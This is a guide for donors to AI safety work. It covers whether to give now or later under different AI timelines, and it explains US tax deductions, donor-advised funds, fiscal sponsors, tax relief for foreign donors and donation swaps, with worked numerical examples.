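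A donor's choice of whom to defer to matters as much as whether she defers. On Lightcone Commons, funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If a donor with $75,000 and Jaan Tallinn with $10 million both want to fund a $100,000 project, she pays about $740 and he pays the rest. If she follows the same evaluators as he does, her money mostly saves him money. She adds more by choosing a good evaluator to whom the largest funders give little weight, or a regrantor who works in an area they don't know well. She can also ask any adviser which recommendations are based on work they have examined themselves and which on other people's opinions.

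## Whether to give now or later

A donor who has chosen a group, a fund or an adviser still has to decide whether to give now or invest the money and give it later. Waiting lets the money grow and gives her time to learn. But the money may come too late to affect how AI turns out, or she may never give it.

### A test for waiting

Waiting t years does more good than giving now only if:

(1 + r)^t × (1 − p)^t × (later marginal value ÷ present marginal value) > 1

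Here r is her yearly investment return after inflation, and p is the yearly chance that the money comes too late or that she never gives it.

Suppose r is 7%, p is 15% and she waits two years. Her investment grows by a factor of 1.07² = 1.145, and the chance that the money is still useful and she still gives it is 0.85² = 0.72. Multiplying the two gives 0.83, so a dollar given in two years has to do about 21% more good than a dollar given today to justify the wait.

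Now suppose the field's budget doubles in those two years. A common model of diminishing returns assumes that total good rises with the logarithm of total spending, so doubling the budget halves the value of the next dollar. The test then gives 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.41, which means that a saved dollar does only as much good as 41 cents given today. She would need a return of 66% a year to break even.

A doubling is plausible, since Manifund's estimates of the field's total more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, though the 2026 figure consists mostly of plans. The halving is less certain, because the logarithm is a convenient assumption that nobody has tested for AI safety and because new money may attract founders with good ideas. If marginal value fell by only a tenth, the test would give 0.74, which still favours giving now.

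The donor controls part of p, the yearly chance that she never gives the money she has saved. Among people who took Giving What We Can's pledge, 59% recorded a gift in their first year and 36% in their third. If savers dropped out at the same rate, p would be about 22% before counting any risk from AI. Paying the money into a donor-advised fund stops her from spending it on herself, but she may still put off the grants for years.

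### The case for patience

Outside AI, the argument for waiting to give is stronger than most donors assume. The economist Philip Trammell, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made this argument for 80,000 Hours in *Becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). He thinks today is unlikely to be the time when money does the most good, just as the needy person a donor passes in the street is unlikely to be the one who needs her money most. US shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation over the past century, a rate at which money doubles about every ten years and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred.

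The cost of helping people also rises over time, so Trammell compares its growth with the return on investments. Suppose investments pay 6% a year, and buying the same amount of wellbeing will cost 4% more next year because people will be richer. The two-point gap exists because most investors would rather enjoy things sooner, an impatience that economists measure with the "rate of pure time preference" (RPTP). A donor who cares equally about people this year and next can gain those two points every year she waits. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* makes the same argument and holds that it works even if the donor learns nothing in the meantime.

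In Trammell's example, if rich countries grow by 2% a year and the fund earns 4.4%, then after 279 years their investors will be 250 times richer than today's, but the fund will be 165,000 times larger. Giving it to those investors would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. He doesn't recommend this, but it shows how much compound growth can make up for the recipients being richer.

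Waiting also allows learning. Two centuries ago no donor could have known that mosquito nets prevent malaria, because nobody knew what caused it.

The main risk of giving later is that the money will be lost first. Islamic charitable endowments called waqfs came to own more than a tenth of some economies, including Egypt's, but most eventually lost their property to governments or war. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* points out that poor people can also invest money themselves. If they received $10 billion today and put it in an index fund returning 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion by 2126.

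### How short AI timelines weaken it

Trammell made an exception for people who expect AI to transform the world within about ten years, agreeing that they have an important but temporary opportunity to spend now. If AI causes a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to help, and if it makes everyone rich, there may be little left for a donor to fix. He thought it was unclear whether people who expect the change to take longer should give now or later.

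A danger that nobody can reduce affects the choice between giving now and giving later much less than people expect. The example in Wiblin and colleagues' interview is deadly rays from space with a 1% chance of wiping everyone out each year, which adds one percentage point to p and barely changes the decision. Risk from AI matters more because a donor may be able to reduce it, and that work has to be done before the systems arrive. Short timelines therefore raise the marginal value of giving now as well as p.

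Forecasts of advanced AI made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In late July, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May, and their median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

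The table converts each forecast into a yearly chance, assuming the chance stays constant. It uses a 7% return and counts only the risk that the money comes too late.

| Forecast | Yearly chance (p) | What a gift in two years must do to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, 60% by the end of 2028 | 30% | 78% more good per dollar |
| Metaculus, October 2032 | 11% | 10% more |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2050 | 3% | No more than 7% less |

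The three forecasts describe different events, and money won't become useless on the day any of them happens. The institute's experts set a demanding standard, under which AI has to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical job. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. Metaculus's date seems the most reasonable of the three for planning. Adding a 4% or 5% yearly chance that the donor never gives brings p to the 15% in the first example.

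Models built for AI safety funders imply much faster spending than Trammell would recommend for an ordinary cause, though the rates differ. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* advised spending about 3% of capital a year, starting a few decades before artificial general intelligence is expected. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommended at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought the field was then spending at most 3%.

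A donor who expects AI to take decades may still have reason to give now. Her timeline affects what she should fund more than when she should give. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which matters more if AI comes late but will probably take a long time. By contrast, detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon.

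### Giving before Anthropic's employees do

Many donors now expect the field's budget to grow sharply once Anthropic's staff can give. Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argued that people who share the staff's outlook should give before then. He imagines a charity that will get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 adds 9% to this year's budget but would add only 1% to next year's. In the logarithmic model, it does almost nine times as much good this year as next, and no ordinary investment could make up that difference in twelve months.

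He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy started funding it, and didn't want to repeat the mistake. He and his wife had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings and gave 81%. Their net worth still rose by 18% after inflation, because share prices went up.

Kaufman said he could be wrong if Anthropic failed, if it took a long time to go public, or if its employees wanted to fund other things. At the time, Anthropic was reportedly worth about $300 billion, and traders on a prediction market expected it to list in June 2027. It went public seven months before that date, at about five times that valuation. Most employees can't give away their shares until spring, so gifts made this winter will still reach nonprofits before theirs.

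His third doubt remains, and it matters much more for some groups than for others. If Anthropic's employees fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, an extra dollar for that research will soon do less good. They are less likely to fund PauseAI US, so a dollar given to it in two years may do about as much good as one given now. The test result would then be 0.83 instead of 0.41, so waiting would still be worse than giving now, but by much less.

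The 2026 essay that called for "unhobbled donors", people willing to give quickly and take risks, made a broader version of the argument. It said that newcomers to the field need time before they can do useful work, that new groups need years to earn the trust of politicians and journalists, and that whoever first defines a policy debate has lasting influence on it. These are reasons to fund training and new organisations early. The essay also cited the midterm elections, but that opportunity has passed.

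The author proposed two ways to bring forward money that isn't yet available. One is a donor swap. Someone who mainly cares about malaria could give $20,000 to an AI safety group this winter, and an Anthropic employee could promise to give $25,000 to a malaria charity once she can move her shares. Both causes gain only if she keeps her word. The second is for her to borrow against the shares she plans to donate. If the shares fell far enough, though, they would no longer cover the loan and she would owe the difference.

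### Saving in order to invest in AI

The strongest recent argument for waiting accepts that powerful AI is close. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), by MacAskill and Tom Davidson, discusses early research on the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems would improve AI very quickly. The two think a donor who believes it is coming could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing, because markets don't seem to expect it. They also argue that donors don't have to spend their money before artificial general intelligence arrives, and suggest spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, when it could pay for AI systems to do the work.

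In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors give about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N recommends 30–50% instead. A donor with $200,000 set aside would then give $60,000–100,000 by that date rather than $10,000.

The main objection to waiting is that other donors who expect an AI boom already own AI shares. Carol N imagines a donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until her money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that others are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and she will supply 1% of the total. Trammell had similarly argued that in politics, a donor's share of all wealth matters more than the amount she has.

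If everyone's money grows at the same rate, the growth cancels out in the test, because the donor has (1 + r)^t times as much money but the next dollar is worth (1 + r)^t times less. That leaves (1 − p)^t, which is 0.72 over two years if p = 15%. She should therefore wait only if she expects opportunities in two years to be at least 38% better for reasons unrelated to money. Ordinary donors may do worse. If her index fund earned 7% a year while the rest of the field's money grew by 50% a year, the result would be 0.37. This overstates the problem somewhat, because rich donors spend much more slowly than their wealth grows.

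Carol N also doubts that humans will still have much influence by the time AI systems can run a foundation. Donating now gives new groups time to grow and shows donors which grants work, neither of which can be done quickly later. Manifund, which published this reply, earns fees on donations and so gains when people give sooner, but the argument about other donors' shares holds regardless.

Zvi Mowshowitz was much harsher, calling MacAskill's view "so bonkers" that he couldn't understand how MacAskill had reached it. Mowshowitz thinks that by then the world will be beyond help, or will be doing well enough that money is plentiful. Carol N suggests they disagree about something deeper. MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so a donor might do more by improving them than by preventing extinction, and the chance to improve them could come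 later.

The size of the returns is also in dispute. A commenter on Dickens (2026), *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, suggested that an investor in AI could expect 50–100% a year. He reasoned that AI, robotics and chip companies make up perhaps 3% of the world's capital, and that their owners would gain about thirtyfold if those companies came to make up most of it within a decade. Dickens, who assumes 5% a year, replied that good results from the last few years are no reason to expect similar results in future. Shares that have done very well over three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards.

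A 30-fold gain over ten years is about 40% a year, well short of the 66% a donor needs to justify waiting if the field's budget doubles in two years. So even someone who accepts the commenter's reasoning should probably give now, unless she expects much better opportunities later. If she holds AI shares and they crash, she loses much of her donation just when other donors are short of money too. Kaufman told Transformer that at least nobody would reclaim gifts Anthropic's staff had already made, as happened with FTX gifts, because the staff earned their shares legitimately.

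### When a group can't use the money yet

Giving early only helps if the recipient can spend the money early. Kaufman found from running his own project that programmes take time to grow, so he favours gifts that prepare a group for larger sums, such as paying for a manager who can supervise future hires. If a nonprofit has already hired everyone it wants, it will keep a December gift in the bank until 2028, and the donor can no longer change her mind. She can avoid this by asking the group how it would spend her money in the next twelve months.

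Limits on how fast groups can grow don't generally favour waiting. PierreChuzeville's model, in which the field can use less than a seventh of the money available in 2028, implies that an ordinary gift that year would do almost nothing. Waiting makes sense under those conditions only if the field's capacity catches up, which could take years.

A short wait, however, loses little. With the same 7% and 15%, waiting six months gives 1.03 × 0.92 = 0.95, so the later gift has to do only about 5% more good to make up for the delay. A donor who can't choose between AI safety funds might reasonably wait until June. By then, Giving What We Can should have reviewed some of them and the Transformative AI Fund should have published its first report. She shouldn't wait another six months for the next report, because repeated short delays add up to a long one.

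### Choices in between

A multi-year promise can let a nonprofit act before it has all the money. Suppose a nonprofit wants to hire a researcher for two years at $200,000 a year. Few people will leave a secure job for a post with only twelve months of funding. If two engineers each promise $100,000 a year for two years, the nonprofit can hire now, although half the money won't arrive until the second year. The nonprofit then bears the risk that a donor won't pay. If each engineer independently has a 10% chance of losing her job or changing her mind before the second payment, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them won't pay. When FTX collapsed in 2022, some grantees did not receive money they had been promised. An engineer who already has the second year's money can reduce the risk by setting it aside in a donor-advised fund.

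Giving a set share each year suits someone with a lump sum and no firm opinion about timing. Dickens had to decide when to give after putting money from a technology start-up into a donor-advised fund. The effects of early gifts can compound, and later gifts benefit from better information, so he wanted to give equal amounts every year until the singularity, the point after which he thinks his money will no longer matter. Since he doesn't know when that will be, he divides the money between possible dates. With $200,000 and equal chances that it comes in five or ten years, he would spread $100,000 over five years and the other $100,000 over ten. That comes to $30,000 a year for the first five years and $10,000 a year for the next five.

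When the singularity's date is uncertain, with a median of seven years from now, the best plan in his model is to give about 20% of the original sum in the first year and less each year after that. He advises recalculating before each donation, because every year without a singularity changes the odds. The model leaves out investment returns and other people's donations. Including the donations expected from Anthropic's staff would make the early gifts even larger.

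Keeping a small reserve is worthwhile if emergencies are common enough. Suppose a dollar does four times as much good in an emergency as in an ordinary gift today, and ordinary gifts will do half as much good in two years. The donor checks at the end of each year, spends the reserve on any emergency she finds, and gives it away normally after two years if there is none. With a 7% return and p = 15%, a reserved dollar does as much good as $1.52 given now if the chance of an emergency is 20% a year, but only as much as 71 cents if the chance is 5%. The reserve breaks even at about 10%.

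A crash in AI shares would be one such emergency, because groups would lose much of their funding at once. Chen's discussion includes a guess that an 80% fall within two years has a 10% chance of happening, or about 5% a year, which is too low to justify a reserve by itself. But a large funder might drop a good group without warning, or a government might suddenly ask for expert advice on a new law. The reserve has to be in cash or short-term bonds, since an index fund full of technology shares would fall in the same crash. A donor who isn't in regular contact with grantmakers, regrantors or nonprofit staff will probably hear about an emergency after it is over, so she should give now.

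## Tax rules, donor-advised funds and giving across borders

A US donor must make a gift by 31 December 2026 to deduct it from her 2026 income. A cheque counts on the day she posts it, and a card payment counts on the day of the charge. Shares that the issuing company holds for her count only once the company has transferred them on its books, and a promise counts only when she pays it. The IRS, the US tax agency, sets out these rules in its guide for donors, *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*.

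The rates and limits below apply to gifts made in 2026. They are general information, not personal tax advice, and anyone giving a large sum should consult a tax adviser.

### Who gets a US deduction

A deduction lowers a donor's taxable income, so someone with a 35% tax rate saves $35 for each $100 she deducts. Taxpayers can either take a standard deduction or itemise, which means adding up their state taxes, mortgage interest, gifts and other allowed costs. The standard deduction in 2026 is $16,100 for a single person and $32,200 for a married couple. Most people take it, and last year their gifts saved them no tax. In 2026 they can also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts, or $2,000 for a couple, according to the IRS's *Form 1040-ES Estimated Tax for Individuals*.

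People who itemise now get no deduction for the first 0.5% of their income that they give away. Donors in the top 37% bracket, which starts at $640,600 for a single person, face a further limit, which the IRS (2025) announced in October. It cuts their itemised deductions by up to 5.4%, so each $100 they deduct saves them about $35 in tax instead of $37.

An engineer who earns $400,000 and gives $100,000 in cash to charity can deduct $98,000, because gifts count only above a floor of 0.5% of her income, or $2,000. If her state taxes and other itemized deductions already exceed the standard deduction, this saves her $34,300. The floor matters more for small gifts. If she gives only $1,538 all year, she can deduct nothing. A $1,538 gift to charity therefore costs her the same as $1,000 to an advocacy group only if she has already given $2,000 to other charities.

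A US donor can deduct cash gifts of up to 60% of her income in one year, and gifts of long-held shares of up to 30%. She can carry any excess forward for five years.

Most people who give a tenth of an ordinary salary save very little tax under these rules. Someone who earns $90,000, gives $9,000 and has nothing else to itemise will take the standard deduction plus the new $1,000 deduction, which saves her $220. She can save more by "bunching" several years' gifts into one. If she gives $27,000 in one year and nothing in the next two, she can itemise $26,550 in the first year. That is $10,450 more than the standard deduction and saves her about $2,300, compared with $660 over three years of equal gifts. Bunching only two years' gifts would save her $319, less than the $440 she would get from claiming the $1,000 deduction in both years.

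Kiplinger's *3 Major Changes to the 2026 Charitable Deduction* predicts that the floor will push more high earners towards bunching. The engineer would gain little from bunching, since avoiding the floor for a year saves her $700 on a $100,000 gift. If she saved up for two years to bunch her gifts, the good lost through the delay would probably outweigh that saving. A donor who bunches should bring future gifts forward rather than delay current ones.

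### Giving shares instead of selling them

Suppose a donor owns $10,000 of stock that she bought for $2,000. If she sells it, she pays tax on the $8,000 gain. The top federal rate on gains from investments held for more than a year is 23.8% (a 20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income). If she gives the shares to a charity instead, nobody pays that tax, since the charity is exempt when it sells them.

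| | Sells the shares and gives the cash | Gives the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Capital gains tax | $1,904 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $8,096 | $10,000 |
| Tax saved by a 35% deduction | $2,834 | $3,500 |
| Cost to the donor | $7,166 | $6,500 |

Each dollar the charity receives costs her 65 cents if she gives shares and 89 cents if she sells them first. The engineer on $400,000 would pay 18.8% on the gain rather than 23.8%, so she would avoid about $1,500 in capital gains tax by giving shares. A donor who wants to keep the investment can give away her old shares and buy new ones with the cash she would have donated, which resets her taxable gain to zero.

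To take the full deduction, she must have owned the shares for more than a year. Otherwise she can usually deduct only the $2,000 she paid for them. If shares have lost value, she should instead sell them, claim the loss on her tax return and give the cash.

Gifts of property over $500 need an extra tax form, and above $5,000 the donor usually also needs a professional valuation, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*. Shares that trade freely on a stock exchange don't need a valuation because they have a public price. Large gifts of shares in a private company such as OpenAI do need one, and gifts of shares under a lock-up may as well.

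For early employees of AI companies, the income limit can matter more than the tax rate. The 50,000 shares that the Anthropic employee pledged are worth about $4.2 million at the offer price. If her only income is a $400,000 salary, she can deduct $120,000 of the gift this year and the same in each of the next five, or $720,000 in all, and can never deduct the rest. If she sells her other 50,000 shares in the year she makes the gift, her income rises to about $4.5 million and she can deduct nearly $2 million altogether. Employees who plan to do both may therefore benefit from doing them in the same calendar year. She gets no deduction for Anthropic's matching shares, because they come from the company.

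She avoids tax on the gain whichever year she chooses, but the gain may be smaller than it looks. People with restricted stock units owe income tax on the shares' value when they receive the shares, so only the rise since then counts as a gain.

### How a donor-advised fund works

A donor-advised fund (DAF) separates the date of the deduction from the date on which a nonprofit gets the money. If the engineer wants to use one for $100,000 of shares, the steps are:

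1. She opens an account with a sponsor, which is itself a charity, and transfers the shares. She can't take them back, because the sponsor now owns them.
2. She deducts the gift this year, within the same income limits as a gift to any other public charity. The sponsor has to confirm in writing that it has "exclusive legal control" of the assets. The $1,000 deduction for people who don't itemise excludes DAFs, according to Miami University's notes for donors.
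3. The sponsor sells the shares and puts the money into an investment portfolio that she picks from a list. It grows tax-free.
4. When she has chosen a nonprofit, she recommends a grant. The sponsor checks that the recipient is eligible. It may refuse, though it rarely has a reason to.
5. The sponsor sends the money, usually with her name on it. Less than 4% of grants are anonymous, according to the DAF Research Collaborative's *The National Study on Donor Advised Funds* (2024).

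Large sponsors typically charge around 0.6% a year on accounts of this size, about $600 here, and the investment funds take their own fees. The engineer gets one receipt instead of ten and can donate shares to support nonprofits too small to have a brokerage account. A DAF also suits bunching, since the donor on $90,000 could pay in three years' gifts at once and still send her charities $9,000 a year. Leddy reports in *OBBB Charitable Deduction Rules Reshape Giving Strategies* that the new floor is leading some taxpayers to consider DAFs for bunching.

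A DAF can't give money to individuals, just as it can't give to candidates or PACs. According to the Council on Foundations' *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*, the ban covers cheques to a university for the benefit of a named person, but the university may accept a grant and choose the scholar without the donor's involvement. So a donor can't use her DAF to pay a particular independent researcher's rent, although she can fund a fellowship that he might receive.

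A donor-advised fund can make grants to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group or a foreign nonprofit if the money goes to charitable work and the fund's sponsor monitors how the group spends it, but many sponsors won't do that monitoring. Donors also can't receive more than a trivial benefit from a grant. The U.S. Code taxes a larger benefit at 125% of its value.

### How quickly the money comes out

Critics say that too much money stays in DAFs, which have no deadline for making grants. *The annual DAF report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025) compiles the sponsors' tax filings for the 2024 fiscal year. Donors put in $89.64 billion that year and the accounts granted $64.89 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's extract. Assets reached $326.45 billion, in 3.56 million accounts.

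The report puts the payout rate at 25.3%, five times the minimum required of private foundations. This rate is the year's grants divided by assets at the start of the year, which were about $256 billion. Adding the year's new contributions to those assets lowers the rate to 19%.

The typical account pays out much more slowly than either figure suggests. The DAF Research Collaborative found that over the three years to 2022, the median account paid out 9% a year and 22% of accounts made no grant at all. The average was 18%, pulled up by people who empty their accounts soon after filling them. Someone who treats a DAF as a savings account for charity is probably closer to the median.

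The estimate that Anthropic's employees could give AI safety $760 million a year is based on a 5% payout. At the median account's 9%, it would be about $1.4 billion, and at 25.3%, $3.8 billion. But neither rate comes from accounts like these. The pledges and the match, worth about $66 billion at the offer price, would add a fifth to what US DAFs held in 2024, and much of the money would arrive within a year or two in the accounts of people with little experience of giving. Adam Nash, who runs the DAF provider Daffy and so stands to gain from such accounts, told the Associated Press in a story carried by KSL that he expects this younger generation to give faster.

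Critics have two main complaints about donor-advised funds (DAFs). The first is that sponsors earn fees on the assets they hold, so they have a reason to let accounts grow. SSIR's *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds* proposes a public ranking of sponsors by the share of assets they pay out. The second is that DAFs are unfair to taxpayers. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) estimate that the public subsidises up to 73 cents of each dollar the richest Americans donate, and object that these donors prefer intermediaries to direct support. The public bears that cost when the money enters a DAF, even if a working charity doesn't receive it for ten years.

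An individual donor faces the incentive problem too, because once she has taken the deduction she has no tax reason to make the grant. Jon Bergdoll, a researcher at Indiana University, thought that tax-driven gifts in 2025 had almost certainly gone mostly into foundations and DAFs, and would reach charities when the donors had already planned to give, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Giving USA report shows donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Delay does more harm in AI safety than in most causes, but a donor can guard against it by scheduling her grants on the day she opens the account.

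### Projects without charity status

Many small AI safety projects aren't charities. A charity needs paperwork, a board and yearly filings, which is too much for two people with a six-month plan. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts gifts for such a project, keeps its books and pays its bills, usually for 5–10% of the money. The project may become part of the sponsor, whose employees then include the project's staff, or it may stay separate and receive grants. Lightcone Infrastructure hosts the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and Manifund does something similar for projects that raise money on its site.

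Suppose the engineer is willing to spend $50,000 after tax on a researcher's project and has already passed the 0.5% floor. If she pays him directly, he gets $50,000, but she can't deduct it. She also has to file a gift tax return because the gift is over $19,000, though she would owe no gift tax unless her lifetime gifts had passed $15 million. If she gives through a sponsor that charges 5%, she can deduct the gift, so she can give $76,900 at the same after-tax cost, and the project gets about $73,100. Her DAF can also pay the sponsor.

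The sponsor must really control the money. A donor can't deduct a gift to a charity if she earmarks it for a particular person, so she can support a project the sponsor has approved but can't use the sponsor to pass money to a friend. With a one-person project, the distinction depends on whether the sponsor would redirect the money if that person stopped doing the work. A careful sponsor will want a written plan and regular reports.

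The project also depends on its sponsor continuing to operate. Open Collective Foundation, which hosted hundreds of US projects, announced in 2024 that it was closing, and all of them had to move elsewhere. A donor making a large gift should ask who holds the money and what happens to it if the sponsor shuts down.

### Donors outside the United States

Most countries give tax relief only for gifts to their own charities. The United States does too, apart from narrow exceptions for donors with income from Canada, Mexico or Israel. An American who wants to support a research group in Berlin can give to a US charity that funds it. According to the IRS, that charity must approve the work as serving its own purpose and stay free to spend the money elsewhere.

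In the United Kingdom, Gift Aid lets a charity claim back the basic 20% tax that the donor has already paid, so a gift of £800 brings the charity another £200 from the government. A donor who pays the 40% rate can claim £200 for herself, so the charity's £1,000 costs her £600. Relief is highest for people earning between £100,000 and £125,140, who lose part of their tax-free allowance as their income rises. If someone on £120,000 gives £8,000, the charity gets £10,000 and the donor gets £4,000 back. Donors must have paid at least as much tax as the charity claims. They can also give listed shares without paying capital gains tax and deduct the shares' full value from their taxable income.

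German taxpayers can deduct gifts of up to 20% of their income and carry any excess forward. Effektiv Spenden, the German platform with an AI safety fund, takes the gift, issues the receipt and passes the money on. At the 42% rate that many engineers pay, a €10,000 gift costs the donor €5,800 after tax. In the Netherlands, donors can deduct only the part of their ordinary gifts between 1% and 10% of their income. Those limits don't apply if they sign an agreement to give a charity the same amount every year for at least five years. The Dutch relief is worth at most about 37.5% of the amount deducted.

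France is more generous, taking 66% of a gift off the donor's tax bill for gifts of up to 20% of taxable income. Canada offers a federal credit of 29–33% on most of what a person gives above C$200, and the provinces add their own credits.

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that an EU country can't refuse tax relief on a donation just because the charity is in another member state. The donor still has to prove that the charity would qualify under the rules of the donor's own country, which is so much work that most donors use an intermediary.

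Giving What We Can is the most useful platform for AI safety. Gifts to Forethought through it qualify for tax relief in three countries because the donor is legally giving to a charity in her own country, which then funds Forethought. US donors can also give shares this way. Forethought prefers Every.org for US gifts over $100,000. Donors elsewhere who want to give more than $20,000 can ask Forethought to look for a deductible route, though it may not find one. Each platform handles only the groups it has vetted, so the choice of platform also limits which charities a donor can support.

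### Donation swaps

Two donors in different countries can sometimes get around these limits by giving to each other's charities. Suppose a German wants to give €10,000 to an American AI safety group but can't deduct the gift, and an American plans to give the same amount to a malaria charity that takes deductible gifts in both countries. If the German gives to the malaria charity and the American gives to the AI safety group, both charities get what the donors intended, and the German's gift costs her €5,800 after tax.

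Her alternative is to give the AI safety group €5,800 directly, with no relief. If she values only the AI safety gift, the swap is better if it has more than a 58% chance of working. It can fail in two ways. The American may not pay, which the pair can guard against by giving in instalments and exchanging receipts. Or he may have been planning to fund the AI safety group anyway, in which case she has added €10,000 to malaria work and nothing to AI safety. Receipts wouldn't show this, so a partner with a long record of giving to malaria charities is safer than a stranger who says he would have given to them.

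The legal status of donation swaps is uncertain. The IRS defines a charitable contribution as voluntary and made without expecting anything of equal value in return. A gift made in exchange for someone else's gift might fail that test, especially if the two donors have signed a binding contract. The IRS also doesn't let donors deduct a gift that depends on a future event unless the event is virtually certain to happen. Other countries have their own rules against artificial arrangements. An informal understanding between friends is probably less risky than a contract, but the donors have to trust each other to follow through.

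Donors should never swap a charitable gift for a political one. If an engineer on a work visa offers to fund a colleague's favourite charity in return for the colleague's gift to a US candidate, that could count as an illegal foreign contribution, and both could be liable.

### The main vehicles

| Vehicle | Who can use it | What it can fund | Tax effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash gift to a charity | US taxpayers | 501(c)(3) charities | Itemisers deduct what they give above 0.5% of income; others deduct up to $1,000 ($2,000 for couples) |
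| Gift of shares held over a year | US taxpayers whose shares have risen | Charities and DAFs that accept shares | No capital gains tax; full value deductible, up to 30% of income a year |
| DAF | US taxpayers, mainly those who itemise | Charities; not candidates, PACs or individuals | Same as cash or shares, in the year the money goes in |
| Fiscal sponsor | US taxpayers; others if the sponsor is in their country | Approved projects without charity status | Same as a gift to the sponsor, which takes a fee |
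| Direct gift | Anyone, but only citizens and permanent residents for candidates and PACs | Individuals, advocacy groups, candidates and PACs | No deduction |
| Gift Aid | UK taxpayers | UK charities, including ones that fund groups abroad | Charity receives 25% more; higher-rate taxpayers claim extra |
| Effektiv Spenden | German taxpayers | The funds and charities it offers | Deductible up to 20% of income |
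| Five-year agreement | Dutch taxpayers | Charities that the tax authority has approved | Deductible without the usual 1% and 10% limits |
| Donation swap | Two donors who trust each other | Charities that only the other donor can deduct | Each claims relief on their own gift, if the tax authority accepts it |
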